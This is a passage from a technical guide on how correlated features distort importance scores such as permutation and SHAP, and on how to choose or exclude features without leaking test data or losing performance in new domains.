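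Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derived formulas for the permutation and drop-and-refit importance scores in linear regression. The permutation score depends on the feature's coefficient and variance, and collinearity does not otherwise affect it. The drop-and-refit score shrinks as collinearity grows and is proportional to the t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error. They checked the formulas on simulated data with 3 to 12 predictors and 20 to 2,000 rows. Linear regression results matched the formulas almost perfectly, and random forests followed the same trends less closely.

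They describe one score as measuring how much a given model relies on a feature, and the other as measuring how necessary the feature is for the prediction task. The scores differ greatly in the two-predictor example. The table shows the increase in squared error relative to the full model.

| Test | Y = X1 + X2 | Y = X1 − X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle X2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shuffle X2 only among rows with similar X1 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
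| Delete X2 and refit | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Shuffle X1 and X2 together | 7.8 | 0.2 |

The first three tests give the same result for both outcomes. Only the last one shows that the pair carries a lot of signal for one outcome and very little for the other. Hooker and Mentch also point out that no score for a single feature shows how important a pair is, so they recommend removing or shuffling pairs together and refitting.

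Conditional permutation, in the second row of the table, keeps shuffled values realistic. However, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that it estimates the same quantity as drop-and-refit importance, so it can greatly understate the importance of highly correlated features.

Ordinary shuffling can also distort importance rankings in flexible models. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for people unlike anyone in its training data. Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 rows with ten features, five of which had a true weight of 1. When two of those five correlated at 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked the pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models kept the correct order because they extend the same straight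 line into regions without data.

They also compared the scores on hourly bike rentals, using a random forest with 14 features. Temperature ranked high when they only shuffled its values, but quite low when they also retrained the forest afterward. An analyst who screened features by the score without retraining might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

Correlation can also lower importance scores, because a model can rely partly on each of several near-duplicates, and shuffling one leaves the others intact. Bladen and colleagues add that tree-based models tend to overstate the importance of correlated features when their effects point the same way and understate it when their effects oppose each other. An analyst who doesn't know the true effects can't tell whether a given score is too high or too low.

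### SHAP values when features share information

SHAP values are averages over all the orders in which the features could be added, so computing them requires filling in the features not added yet. The interventional version fills them in with values from the dataset as a whole, ignoring correlations. The conditional version uses values that are typical given the features already added.

In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its weight times its difference from its average. For Y = X1 − X2, a person with X1 = 2 and X2 = 1.9 gets contributions of +2 and −1.9, which add up to a prediction of 0.1. If the predictors are normally distributed, both features have an average importance of 0.80, while predictions typically differ from the mean by only 0.25. Both features look important even though their contributions almost entirely cancel.

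The conditional version has the opposite problem. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the example of a model that outputs X1 and never uses X2. If the two are correlated, X2 still gets a nonzero conditional SHAP value. At a correlation of 0.95, again with normal predictors, the average importance is 0.45 for X1 and 0.38 for X2.

Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional one tests the model on combinations of values that never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*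 (2020) finds serious faults in both, but notes that giving credit to an unused feature can help expose proxies such as those in redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods. The interventional version is suited to debugging, where an analyst needs to know which columns the model uses, while the conditional version is better for finding out what information reaches a prediction by any route.

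### Evidence for deleting before reading importance

Lee and Miyamoto (2025) argue in *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* that analysts should remove strongly correlated features before interpreting a model. They predicted the band gap, which determines how well a material conducts electricity, for 270 inorganic compounds. The target came from a slow, accurate calculation, and the 18 features included the result of a faster one, which had a correlation of 0.98 with the target. They used support vector regression, which can fit curved relationships, and repeated everything on 20 random splits of the compounds into training and test sets.

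One feature measured how much the atoms in a compound differ in atomic number, and another measured how much they differ in mass. Heavier atoms have higher atomic numbers, so the two features correlated at 0.995. In the full model, the spread in mass ranked third by SHAP importance, at 0.67. Its SHAP values had the opposite sign to those of the spread in atomic number, so the two largely cancelled, as in the difference example. When Lee and Miyamoto removed the spread in atomic number and refitted the model, the spread in mass dropped to 15th, at 0.03. Permutation importance and the coefficients of a linear model changed in the same way.

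In the difference example, the cancelling weights captured a real signal, which deleting a column destroyed. Here the weights cancelled only because the columns were near-duplicates, so deleting one did not increase the error. SHAP values look the same in both cases, but comparing the error with and without the column distinguishes them. Lee and Miyamoto built that comparison into their filter. For each correlated pair, they retrained the model without each feature in turn. If removing one feature significantly raised the error, they kept it and deleted the other. If neither removal did, they deleted the feature that correlated less with the band gap. They stopped when any further deletion raised the error.

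The procedure removed seven features and left eleven, all with variance inflation factors below 10. No remaining pair correlated above about 0.8, which was a result of the procedure rather than a preset limit. Lee and Miyamoto then ranked the eleven features by importance and trained models on the top few.

| Model | Typical error, similar compounds (eV) | Typical error, 40 unfamiliar compounds (eV) |
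|---|---|---|
| All 18 features | 0.247 | 0.460 |
| Top 5 features | 0.254 | 0.348 |

Unlike the training compounds, the unfamiliar compounds contained transition metals or had four or five elements. The five-feature model was almost as accurate as the full model on familiar chemistry and clearly more accurate on unfamiliar chemistry. That fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a full model trained on few rows does badly once correlations change.

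The gain can't be credited to the correlation filter alone, though. Lee and Miyamoto report better results on unfamiliar compounds for sets of four to eight features, not for the eleven that the filter left. They also ranked features by their importance on test compounds, which may slightly overstate the smaller models' performance on the familiar data.

Results from other fields also support deletion before ranking. In *PRESOL* (2025), a system for forecasting solar flares, several algorithms applied to the same data ranked some features quite differently. After features correlated above 0.9 were removed, every algorithm ranked the same one first. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *Validity of Feature Importance in Low-Performing Machine Learning for Tabular Biomedical Data*, tested how stable random forests' feature rankings are when a model gets worse from losing either features or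 rows. In 16 of 20 comparisons, removing correlated features first made the rankings more stable under the loss of features, relative to the loss of rows.

When several algorithms rank the same feature highest after correlated predictors have been removed, their agreement is weaker evidence of that feature's importance than it seems. In the solar-flare data, the top-ranked feature had correlated strongly with four others, and once those were removed, every algorithm assigned it the importance they would have shared. The algorithms may agree because the filter removed the other features they could have ranked highest.

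### Evidence that deletion gives a different list

Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*. They trained decision trees, linear classifiers and small neural networks to separate cyberattacks from normal network traffic in two datasets, one with 1.2 million records and 91 features and the other with 674,000 records and 77 features. They scored the features by permutation importance, SHAP and the models' own measures.

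At a correlation cut-off of 0.95, 15 features in the larger dataset and 30 in the smaller one were strongly correlated with at least one other feature. Subasi and colleagues removed them all and retrained the trees and networks. The removed features included several that had ranked near the top, such as the minimum and maximum packet length, and different ones took their places. They concluded that correlation is another source of inconsistent explanations, and that removing correlated features can produce a new list of top features that contradicts the original.

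The result is limited evidence about ordinary filtering, which removes one feature from each correlated pair. As they describe the rule, it deletes every feature that has a strongly correlated partner. In the two-predictor example, it would delete both X1 and X2 and lose the whole signal. They also report no accuracy after the deletion, so it is unclear whether the new lists belong to equally good models.

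The third concerns the smaller dataset, where the lists were unstable even before any features were deleted. Six rankings from decision trees, produced by three scoring methods with two random seeds each, had six different features at the top. Changing the optimisation method or how many records the neural network processed at a time also changed its list, but barely changed its accuracy. Because a new random seed also changes the list, it is hard to attribute a change after deletion to the deletion itself.

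The instability matters because it may mean that no single list of features is correct, with or without a filter. A decision tree scored above 0.996 on every measure for both datasets, so several different sets of features may be enough to detect the attacks, and small changes in training could switch a model from one set to another. Subasi and colleagues recommend explanations that do not rank features, such as showing what would have to change for the model to classify a record differently.

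The two studies are compatible. Lee and Miyamoto found that a near-duplicate can inflate a feature's importance score, and that deleting the duplicate, after checking the error, removes the inflation. Subasi and colleagues found that the list of important features then depends on which ones the analyst deleted. An analyst who reports importance scores can therefore retrain with several random seeds and with the other member of each correlated pair, and report only the features that stay near the top.

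### Noise features that rank highest

Correlation can even push features with no effect to the top of an importance ranking. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated 1,000 rows with five features and the outcome Y = X1 + X2 + noise, so the other three features had no effect. They trained a random forest and measured impurity importance, which adds up how much the splits on each feature reduce the spread of the outcome. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three patterns of correlation.

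The two real features, X1 and X2, ranked highest when all the features were independent and when every pair correlated at 0.8. But when X1 and X2 correlated at only 0.5 with each other and every other pair still correlated at 0.8, all three noise features ranked above both of them.

The covariances with the outcome explain why. X1's covariance with Y is its own variance plus its covariance with X2, or 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A noise feature's is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Each noise feature is correlated with both real ones, so on its own it predicts their sum better than either of them does. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so it often chooses a noise feature. When every pair correlates at 0.8, X1's covariance rises to 1.8, and the real features again have the higher covariance with Y.

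Automatic deletion can make this worse. No pair correlates above 0.8, so the usual filter with that cut-off deletes nothing. The variance inflation factors are 22.7 for the real features and 11.7 for the noise features, so an analyst who deletes the column with the highest factor will delete a real one. If that column is X1, a linear model loses only about 1.5% of the signal and the remaining factors all fall below 4, so the deletion appears to have worked. But the weight on X2 drops from 1 to 0.09 and each noise feature gets a weight of 0.59, which makes the interpretation almost completely wrong.

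Fröhlich and colleagues propose a method that keeps every feature. Before the forest evaluates a split on a feature, the method reweights the rows so that the feature no longer correlates with the others. In their simulations, it identified the real features more reliably. Heavy weights on a few unusual rows leave the model with less usable data, so the method lets the analyst set a minimum effective sample size.

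### Shrinking the weights

Ridge regression keeps both columns and adds a penalty on the squared weights. The penalty shrinks the combination of weights that the data determine least precisely the most, which in the two-predictor example is the difference between the two weights. With a penalty of 0.05 on the squared weights, added to the average squared error, the weights become 0.975 and 0.975 for Y = X1 + X2, and 0.5 and −0.5 for Y = X1 − X2.

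| Method | Added error, sum | Added error, difference | Sum, after correlation falls to 0.3 | Difference, after correlation falls to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete X2 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Ridge | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.35 |

These figures assume plenty of data. With 100 rows, the penalty also halves the standard error of the difference between the weights, from 0.63 to 0.32. Ridge therefore corrects most of the effect of variance inflation on predictions, with less harm than deleting a predictor.

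The penalty does not make the weights trustworthy. If the true relationship were Y = 2 × X1, the same penalty would give X1 a weight of 1.48 and X2 a weight of 0.48, even though X2 has no effect.

The lasso penalises the absolute size of the weights instead, which sets some of them to exactly zero. According to *CCMP* (2025), it tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group. The elastic net combines the two penalties and tends to keep or drop the whole group, so the outcome no longer depends on an arbitrary choice. But *CCMP* notes that such methods cannot determine which of two correlated features to drop.

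Penalized methods such as the lasso also do not always drop correlated predictors. In the band-gap data, the lasso kept about 17 of the 18 features on average, and the two near-duplicates still had large weights with opposite signs. Analysts usually choose the penalty by predictive accuracy, and near-duplicates reduce accuracy so little that a weak penalty may be enough.

### Scoring correlated features as a group

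An analyst who wants to learn which features matter can keep them all and score them in clusters. Tanasković, Lazarević and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for identifying individual-specific cardiogram signatures*, trained a random forest to recognise 202 healthy adults from 29 features of their heart signals. Because the task was to recognise people, the identity confounding described earlier was not a flaw.

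Tanasković and colleagues found 31 pairs of features that correlated above 0.7 and grouped them into seven clusters. Shuffling each cluster together showed that five features describing the size and slope of the main spike in the heartbeat mattered most. Shuffling a cluster of three time intervals lowered accuracy by only 0.17%. Scores for single features had been harder to interpret because the forest could use a correlated feature in place of the shuffled one. When the researchers shuffled one feature of the main spike, the importance of the feature most correlated with it rose by 17%, compared with a median rise of 6% among features outside the cluster.

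Two automatic searches selected the same 12 features. A forest trained on those 12 identified people with 98.2% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for one trained on all 29.

Deleting a whole cluster and refitting may be safer than shuffling it. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) found that shuffling one variable had almost the same effect on a forest's accuracy as removing it, but shuffling three or more lowered accuracy further than removing them did. Cluster scores also depend on the cut-off that defines the clusters, and they do not show which variable in a cluster is responsible for the score.

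### Choosing which measurement to keep

Sometimes an analyst has to delete one of two correlated columns because each measurement costs money or a form has room for only one question. Statistics rarely settle which one to delete. When two columns correlate at 0.95, models with either one often perform about equally well, and the small gap between them may be chance. When Lee and Miyamoto switched to deleting the feature with the higher variance inflation factor, the error on familiar compounds changed only from 0.252 to 0.255 eV, and the final five features were the same.

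Knowledge of the subject is a better guide to which predictor to keep. The analyst can ask which measurement is more reliable, which will already be recorded when the model makes its prediction, and which is more likely to affect the outcome directly. A direct cause is usually the safer choice if the model will be used elsewhere, because its link to the outcome does not depend on a correlation that may change. In the wine data, for example, a winemaker would probably keep alcohol rather than density, since many things besides alcohol affect density.

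Choosing features with subject knowledge does not guarantee the most accurate model. An earlier team used physical reasoning to choose five features for the same band-gap data. Lee and Miyamoto tested that set and found errors of 0.299 eV on familiar compounds and 0.369 eV on unfamiliar ones, compared with 0.254 eV and 0.348 eV for their own five features. The two sets shared three features, and both did better than the full model on unfamiliar compounds.

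Subject knowledge may also suggest replacing both correlated predictors instead of deleting one. The analyst can convert two standardised predictors into their average and their difference, which are uncorrelated, so both variance inflation factors fall to 1 and no information is lost. For the two body weights, the new columns would be the patient's average weight and the change over the year. A doctor can interpret both, and if only one predicts illness, the analyst can delete the other and know what information was removed.

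## Choosing features without inflating the test score

Filtering features by their correlations with each other does not use the outcome, but many analysts also rank features by how strongly they predict the outcome and delete the weakest. If they do this before splitting off the test set, the test outcomes influence which features are kept, and the test score is too high even though the model never trained on a test case.

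### How test outcomes shape the choice

Suppose an analyst randomly labels 30 people as cases and 30 as non-cases, and has 10,000 measurements of pure noise on each person. By chance, the two groups' averages differ by about 0.2 standard deviations on a typical measurement. If the analyst keeps the 50 measurements with the largest differences, the groups differ on those by about 0.8 standard deviations on average.

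The analyst then trains a model on 48 people and tests it on the other 12. Those 12 helped create the gaps, so their values tend to fall on the correct side. The earlier formula for combining many weak features, Φ(0.8 × √(50/2)), gives an AUC close to 1. On new people the AUC is 0.5, because the measurements predict nothing.

### Tumour samples with shuffled labels

Around 2001, several teams reported that two or three genes could classify tumours almost without error. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, gave an early and clear demonstration that much of this accuracy came from choosing the genes before setting aside the test samples. They reanalysed 62 colon samples with 2,000 genes each and 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129.

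One study compared two forms of cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on most of the samples and tests it on the rest. The internal form used genes already chosen using all the samples, while the external form chose the genes again from the training samples each time. With a simple linear rule and three genes, the internal error was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data. The external errors were about 15% and 5%, and even these may be slightly too low, because each gene list had first been cut to 400 using all the samples.

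They then shuffled the colon labels 20 times, so that the genes could not predict them. For each shuffle they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the best boundary between two classes, and repeatedly discarded the genes with the smallest weights. The internal error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. The external error was between 40% and 45%, as expected from data with no signal.

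With the real labels, discarding genes barely changed the external error until about 64 were left, after which the error rose. This made the model much smaller but hardly more accurate.

### Choosing gene probes from 59 blood samples

The blood data in the Parkinson's audit also have far more features than people, with 22,277 gene probes (measurements of gene activity) from 59 people. Datta and Miranda Soberanis ranked the probes either on everyone or separately inside each training fold, using the same folds, models and settings. They ranked by the difference between patients and healthy people, which uses the diagnosis, or by variance, which does not.

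| Ranking | Probes kept | Model | AUC, ranked on everyone | AUC, ranked inside each fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By diagnosis | 50 | Elastic net | 0.998 | 0.711 |
| By diagnosis | 50 | Random forest | 0.963 | 0.747 |
| By diagnosis | 1,000 | Elastic net | 0.997 | 0.797 |
| By diagnosis | 1,000 | Random forest | 0.932 | 0.753 |
| By variance | 50 | Elastic net | 0.502 | 0.518 |
| By variance | 1,000 | Elastic net | 0.485 | 0.483 |

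Ranking the probes by diagnosis using everyone's data, rather than inside the folds, raised the AUC of the 50-probe elastic net by 0.287 (95% interval 0.096 to 0.477). Ranking by diagnosis inside the folds was still worthwhile, because the elastic net did no better than chance with probes chosen by variance.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis conclude that variance filtering does not inflate the test score, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They found that the elastic net with 1,000 variance-filtered probes had shrunk every weight to zero, so it could not benefit from a leak in probe selection. The table has no variance-filtering comparison for the random forest, which did learn from those probes.

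### The size of the effect in ordinary tables

Most tables have far more rows than columns, so features are less likely to look predictive by chance. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured several kinds of leakage on 2,047 datasets, with a median of about 1,900 rows and 18 features. Selecting features before splitting made a negligible difference at typical dataset sizes. In 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, it raised the AUC by 0.018 on average.

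*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026; a different Sharma from the Upstart researcher) found a similar rise of 0.019 after adding at least 150 noise features to each of eight datasets. The rise was about 0.025 for logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier, but only 0.007 for random forests, perhaps because a forest can leave many irrelevant columns unused.

Steps that don't use the outcome mattered much less. Rescaling features or filling in missing values on the whole dataset changed Sharma's average AUC by about 0.001 or less. Sharma cautions that this may not hold elsewhere, and cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that such steps, including variance filtering, can push a cross-validated score up or down. Using only the training data for these steps is still better, since it avoids that risk and takes little extra computing.

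### Nested selection, step by step

Nested cross-validation uses an inner loop to make the choices and an outer loop to score them. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, describe the general scheme, which works as follows for feature selection:

1. Before splitting, remove only the columns that can be ruled out without looking at the data, such as those recorded after the outcome. Keep the patient number as a grouping key.
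2. Divide the people into outer folds, for example five, with all of a person's records in one fold. Set one fold aside.
3. Divide the remaining people into inner folds in the same way.
4. List the settings to try, such as correlation cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.95, or 10, 50 and 200 features. For each setting and each inner fold, use only the inner training data to fill in missing values, rescale, apply the correlation filter, rank the remaining features by their link with the outcome and train the model. Score it on the inner fold left out.
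5. Pick the setting with the best average inner score. Decide in advance how to break ties, for example in favour of fewer features.
6. Repeat the filtering, ranking and training with that setting on everyone outside the outer fold, and predict the outer fold once.
7. Do the same for every outer fold, and calculate the reported score from the outer predictions.
8. For the model that people will use, run steps 3 to 6 on the whole dataset, without a final test. The score from step 7 is the estimate of its performance.

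Running a plain correlation filter before setting aside the test data probably does little harm. But Lee and Miyamoto's version uses the outcome, so running it that early can leak information from the test data, as ranking genes can. Choosing the cut-off by comparing test scores causes the same problem.

Nested cross-validation with five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings trains 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 models. Baygin and colleagues consider nesting unnecessary if the analyst fixed every choice before seeing the data, or has a large test set and uses it only once.

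The nested score may show that feature selection made the model worse. In an example from *bioLeak* (2026), which describes an R package for auditing leakage, choosing the top 100 features inside each fold gave an AUC of 0.610, compared with 0.682 using all the features. Cross-validation should therefore always include a version with no selection.

### Measuring what one exclusion did

The effect of deleting one column can be measured by training a model with it and a model without it on the same training folds, testing both on the same people and recording the difference in score in each fold. A score can change more from one random split to another than it would after most deletions. When Alve divided the 38 students in the phone study in six different ways, the AUC of the same procedure ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82. Comparing a model without the column from one split with a model that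 has it from another would mostly measure this variation.

Repeating the comparison with several random seeds, for both the splits and the models' starting points, averages out some of the noise. The analyst should fix the number of seeds in advance and report the average. In Roth's experiments, reporting the best of ten seeds raised the reported AUC by 0.045 on average, although this effect disappeared once datasets reached about 5,000 rows.

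The repeated differences are not independent, because the training sets share most of their people. An ordinary t-test treats them as independent and so finds differences too easily. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a corrected statistic:

t = d̄ / √((1/J + n_test/n_train) × s²)

Here d̄ is the average difference, s² is the variance of the differences, J is the number of differences, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. The ordinary test has only 1/J inside the brackets.

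Baygin and colleagues give an example with 50 differences from repeated tenfold cross-validation, whose average is 0.025 and standard deviation is 0.040. The ordinary t-test gives t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055. The correction replaces 1/50 with 1/50 + 1/9, which lowers t to 1.73 and raises p to 0.091. More repeats would reuse the same people and shrink only the 1/50 term, so t could never exceed 1.875 if the average and standard deviation stayed the same.

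Nadeau and Bengio checked the test on 500 samples of 300 cases from a letter-recognition dataset. When there was no real difference, the uncorrected test found one far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while the corrected test usually did so close to 10% of the time or slightly less. The correction relies on a rough guess of how strongly the differences correlate. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a brain-imaging paper that uses the same test, cites a proof that no formula can estimate this variance without bias for every dataset. Roth found that the usual 95% interval, calculated from the spread between folds, contained the true value only about 55% of the time.

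A large p-value doesn't show that a deletion was harmless. In the blood data, Datta and Miranda Soberanis compared a random forest on 50 probes, chosen inside each fold, with one on 1,000 probes. The AUC was 0.811 with 50 probes and 0.844 with 1,000, and the corrected test gave p = 0.486. But the 95% interval for the loss in AUC ran from −0.065 to 0.130, so the smaller panel could be considerably worse. An analyst who wants to call a deletion harmless should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then check that the whole interval lies below it.

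### Results by group

Overall scores can hide the effect of excluding a feature. The Boston admission models had the same accuracy with and without race, but their sensitivity for Black patients differed by about 10 percentage points. The comparison should therefore also include calibration, error rates and net benefit for each group.

A small group may have only one or two cases in a fold, so its score in that fold would be almost meaningless. Pooling the held-out predictions from all folds before calculating one score per group is usually better. This assumes that predictions from different folds are on the same scale, which may not be true if the folds chose different models. For the model that detected depression from wrist movement, Alve checked this by replacing each prediction with its rank within its fold, and the AUC stayed at 0.928.

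Combining folds doesn't add cases to a small group. The phone study had seven positive cases and its model detected one, so one more detection would have doubled the sensitivity from 14% to 29%. With so few cases, an analyst can report each group's counts but can't tell whether removing a feature helped or harmed that group.

### Trying many exclusion sets

An analyst deciding which of ten columns to delete has 1,024 possible exclusion sets. If the analyst tries many of them on the same test data and reports the best, that set will have won partly because it happened to suit the people in it. Baygin and colleagues calculate that if 50 models are each right 86% of the time, and each is tested independently on 200 cases, the best will score about 91.2% on average. Models built with different exclusion sets share most of their columns and so make many of the same errors, which usually makes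 the inflation smaller.

Choosing a model configuration by its test score inflates the score enough to matter. Roth found that picking the best configuration this way raised the AUC by 0.040 on average and inflated it in 92% of datasets. Part of the gain was real, because some configurations were better than others, and that part remained even with 100,000 rows.

The remedy is to treat the exclusion sets as settings in step 4, using the inner folds to choose among them and the outer folds to score the result. A significance test must also repeat the search each time the labels are shuffled. In Alve's simulations of eight candidate models, 95% of the shuffled AUCs were below 0.667 when Alve retrained only the winning model, but this threshold rose to 0.719 when Alve repeated the whole search. An AUC of 0.70 would therefore be significant at the 5% level only if the search were not repeated.

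An analyst should also report how many feature sets they tried, including those they abandoned early. Nested cross-validation can't correct for dropping a set after seeing its outer score.

### Whether each fold chooses the same features

Nested selection can choose a different list of features in each outer fold, so the reported score evaluates the selection procedure rather than any one list. Ambroise and McLachlan expected the lists to share only a few genes when there were thousands to choose from. Counting how often each feature is chosen across the folds measures how much the lists overlap.

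Datta and Miranda Soberanis counted how often each probe was selected for their 50-probe panel across 15 folds. Each fold chose from the 1,000 most variable probes, so random selection would put each probe in about 5% of the folds. Nineteen probes appeared in at least half of the folds, and five in at least 80%. That is far more than chance, but the folds were not independent. In fivefold cross-validation, any two training sets share three-quarters of their people, which makes their lists more alike. Comparing lists from two separate halves of the data is a stricter check, although each list is then based on fewer people.

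A feature with a real signal can still have a low count. If two features are near-duplicates, selection may alternate between them from fold to fold, so each appears about half the time. Counting how often any member of a correlated cluster appears avoids this problem.

A feature selected in many folds isn't necessarily relevant to the disease, because a flaw that affects the whole dataset is present in every fold. One of the most stable probes, for the gene *KAT6A*, was selected in 13 of the 15 folds. It was also among the 50 probes that best distinguished the two recruitment waves when only patients were compared, so the model may have been using it partly to detect when or how the clinic collected the sample.

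## Performance in new places and later years

Nested cross-validation estimates how a model will perform on new people from the same sites and years as its training data. Hospitals and governments often use models in other places or later years, where a feature may relate to the outcome differently. On real tabular data, models that keep every feature have usually performed better in these new settings than models that keep the causes of the outcome and drop features whose link with it is local, such as site codes. The argument for dropping those features is sound in principle, because causes should work the same way everywhere.

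### Features with a local meaning

A site code can't help at a new hospital, because that hospital's code never appeared in training. Patterns left in the data by a scanner, or by a recruitment wave like the one in the Parkinson's blood data, cause a similar problem, but there is no column to delete. Differences in local practice are harder to spot, because a column can have the same name at every site and mean something different at each.

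Suppose doctors at hospital A order a certain blood test only when a patient worries them. Among patients who are alike on every other feature, half get the test, and 30% of tested patients deteriorate, compared with 10% of untested ones. Hospital B runs the test routinely but skips it for patients who need urgent treatment. Among the same kind of patients there, half also get the test, but 10% of tested patients deteriorate, compared with 30% of untested ones. The table compares two models trained at hospital A.

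| Model | AUC at A | AUC at B | Error in each patient's risk at A | Error in each patient's risk at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the test column | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 points | 20 points |
| Without the test column | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 points | 10 points |

At hospital B, the model that uses the column ranks patients worse than chance. Deleting the column loses useful information at hospital A but halves the error at hospital B.

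*Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) argues for choosing features by their causal role. For example, a degree from a prestigious university may predict success at work because many successful employees have one, although their skills are what matter. The paper defines the causal features as the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Other researchers keep only the causes. This difference matters because an effect of the outcome, such as a symptom, can be an excellent predictor at one site and a misleading one at another.

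### Invariance

A set of features is invariant between two places if people with the same values of those features have the same distribution of outcomes in both. The direct causes of an outcome should form such a set if the data include all of them and the process linking them to the outcome doesn't change. If smoking raises the risk of a disease by the same amount everywhere, a model based on smoking still works in a town with twice as many smokers.

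A set of features can be invariant even if it includes more than the outcome's causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with skin cancer. Two patient populations have different skin tones, which changes how one symptom appears but may leave another unchanged. In the paper's numerical version, the outcome is the sum of two causes plus noise, and each of two symptoms is the outcome plus its own noise. Every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, both causes are higher by t, and one symptom rises by t more than the outcome does. The table shows the average squared error in the new population for models trained on the old one.

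| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and the stable symptom | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.33 |

The full model gives the shifted symptom a weight of one third, so its predictions are too high by t/3 and its error grows by t²/9. It remains the best model until t reaches about 1.2, and it beats the causes alone until about 2.4. At every value of t, the causes alone have twice the error of the causes plus the stable symptom, so a rule that keeps only causes would hurt accuracy here even after a large shift.

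An analyst usually has to infer from several training sites which features are invariant, and the inference can be wrong. In the same example, suppose that only the first cause differs between two training sites. Many sets of features then look invariant, and the first cause is the only feature they all contain. Invariant causal prediction keeps only the features common to every such set, so it would discard the other cause. The resulting model has an error of 2 + t² in the new population, far worse than the full model.

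### Sixteen prediction tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this question on 16 tables covering health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each table was naturally divided into domains, so they could train models in some domains and test them in another.

They sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and the reverse was hard to argue. A larger set, "arguably causal", added features that plausibly affect the outcome and features that may both affect it and be affected by it. For five tasks they also identified anti-causal features, which the outcome affects. For predicting a diabetes diagnosis, for example, they classed education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causal. Obesity, diet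 and current smoking were arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Receiving food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The researchers trained about 42,000 models, including boosted trees and several kinds of neural network, and chose among them by accuracy on held-out cases from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with every feature were the most accurate in both the training domains and the new domain, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal features came next, and models with only the causal features came last.

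Models with all the features also lost no more accuracy in a new domain than models with only the causal features, and in seven tasks they lost significantly less. Models with only the causal features lost clearly less accuracy only when predicting death in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal features predicted so little that the best models using them essentially predicted the more common outcome for everyone too.

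Adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. This was surprising because, on their own, the anti-causal features predicted no better than a constant guess in the familiar domain and did extremely badly in the new domain in two of the tasks.

Nastl and Hardt may have misclassified some features, so they repeated the comparison after removing each causal feature in turn and after adding single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Almost none of these did better in the new domain than the full set. The exception was the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly in ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. Every subset that beat the full model there lacked the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding. Removing that column helped transfer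 even though it was one of the clearest causes in the study.

Algorithms designed to find causes in data did not solve the problem. One of them, invariant causal prediction, returned causes in only one of six tasks. Another listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

### Why the full models did better

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue in a direct reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, that the study tested the wrong features. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between the causal and full models, many of the features labelled causal were those whose link with the outcome changed most between domains. In the income data these included place of birth and race. For many non-causal features, the link barely changed. If a feature's link with the outcome differs between places, either the feature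 is not really a cause or something unrecorded is interfering, so the theory doesn't guarantee that the feature will transfer.

This explains the result but doesn't justify the advice to delete non-causal features. Nastl and Hardt had already said that their findings don't contradict the theory, only the assumption that ordinary tables meet its conditions. Careful experts produced these labels, and an analyst with a similar table would probably do no better.

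Machlanski and colleagues also simulated an outcome that depends on one cause and several non-causal features. The full model performed better on test data where the non-causal features kept their effects, and the causal model performed better where those effects were reversed.

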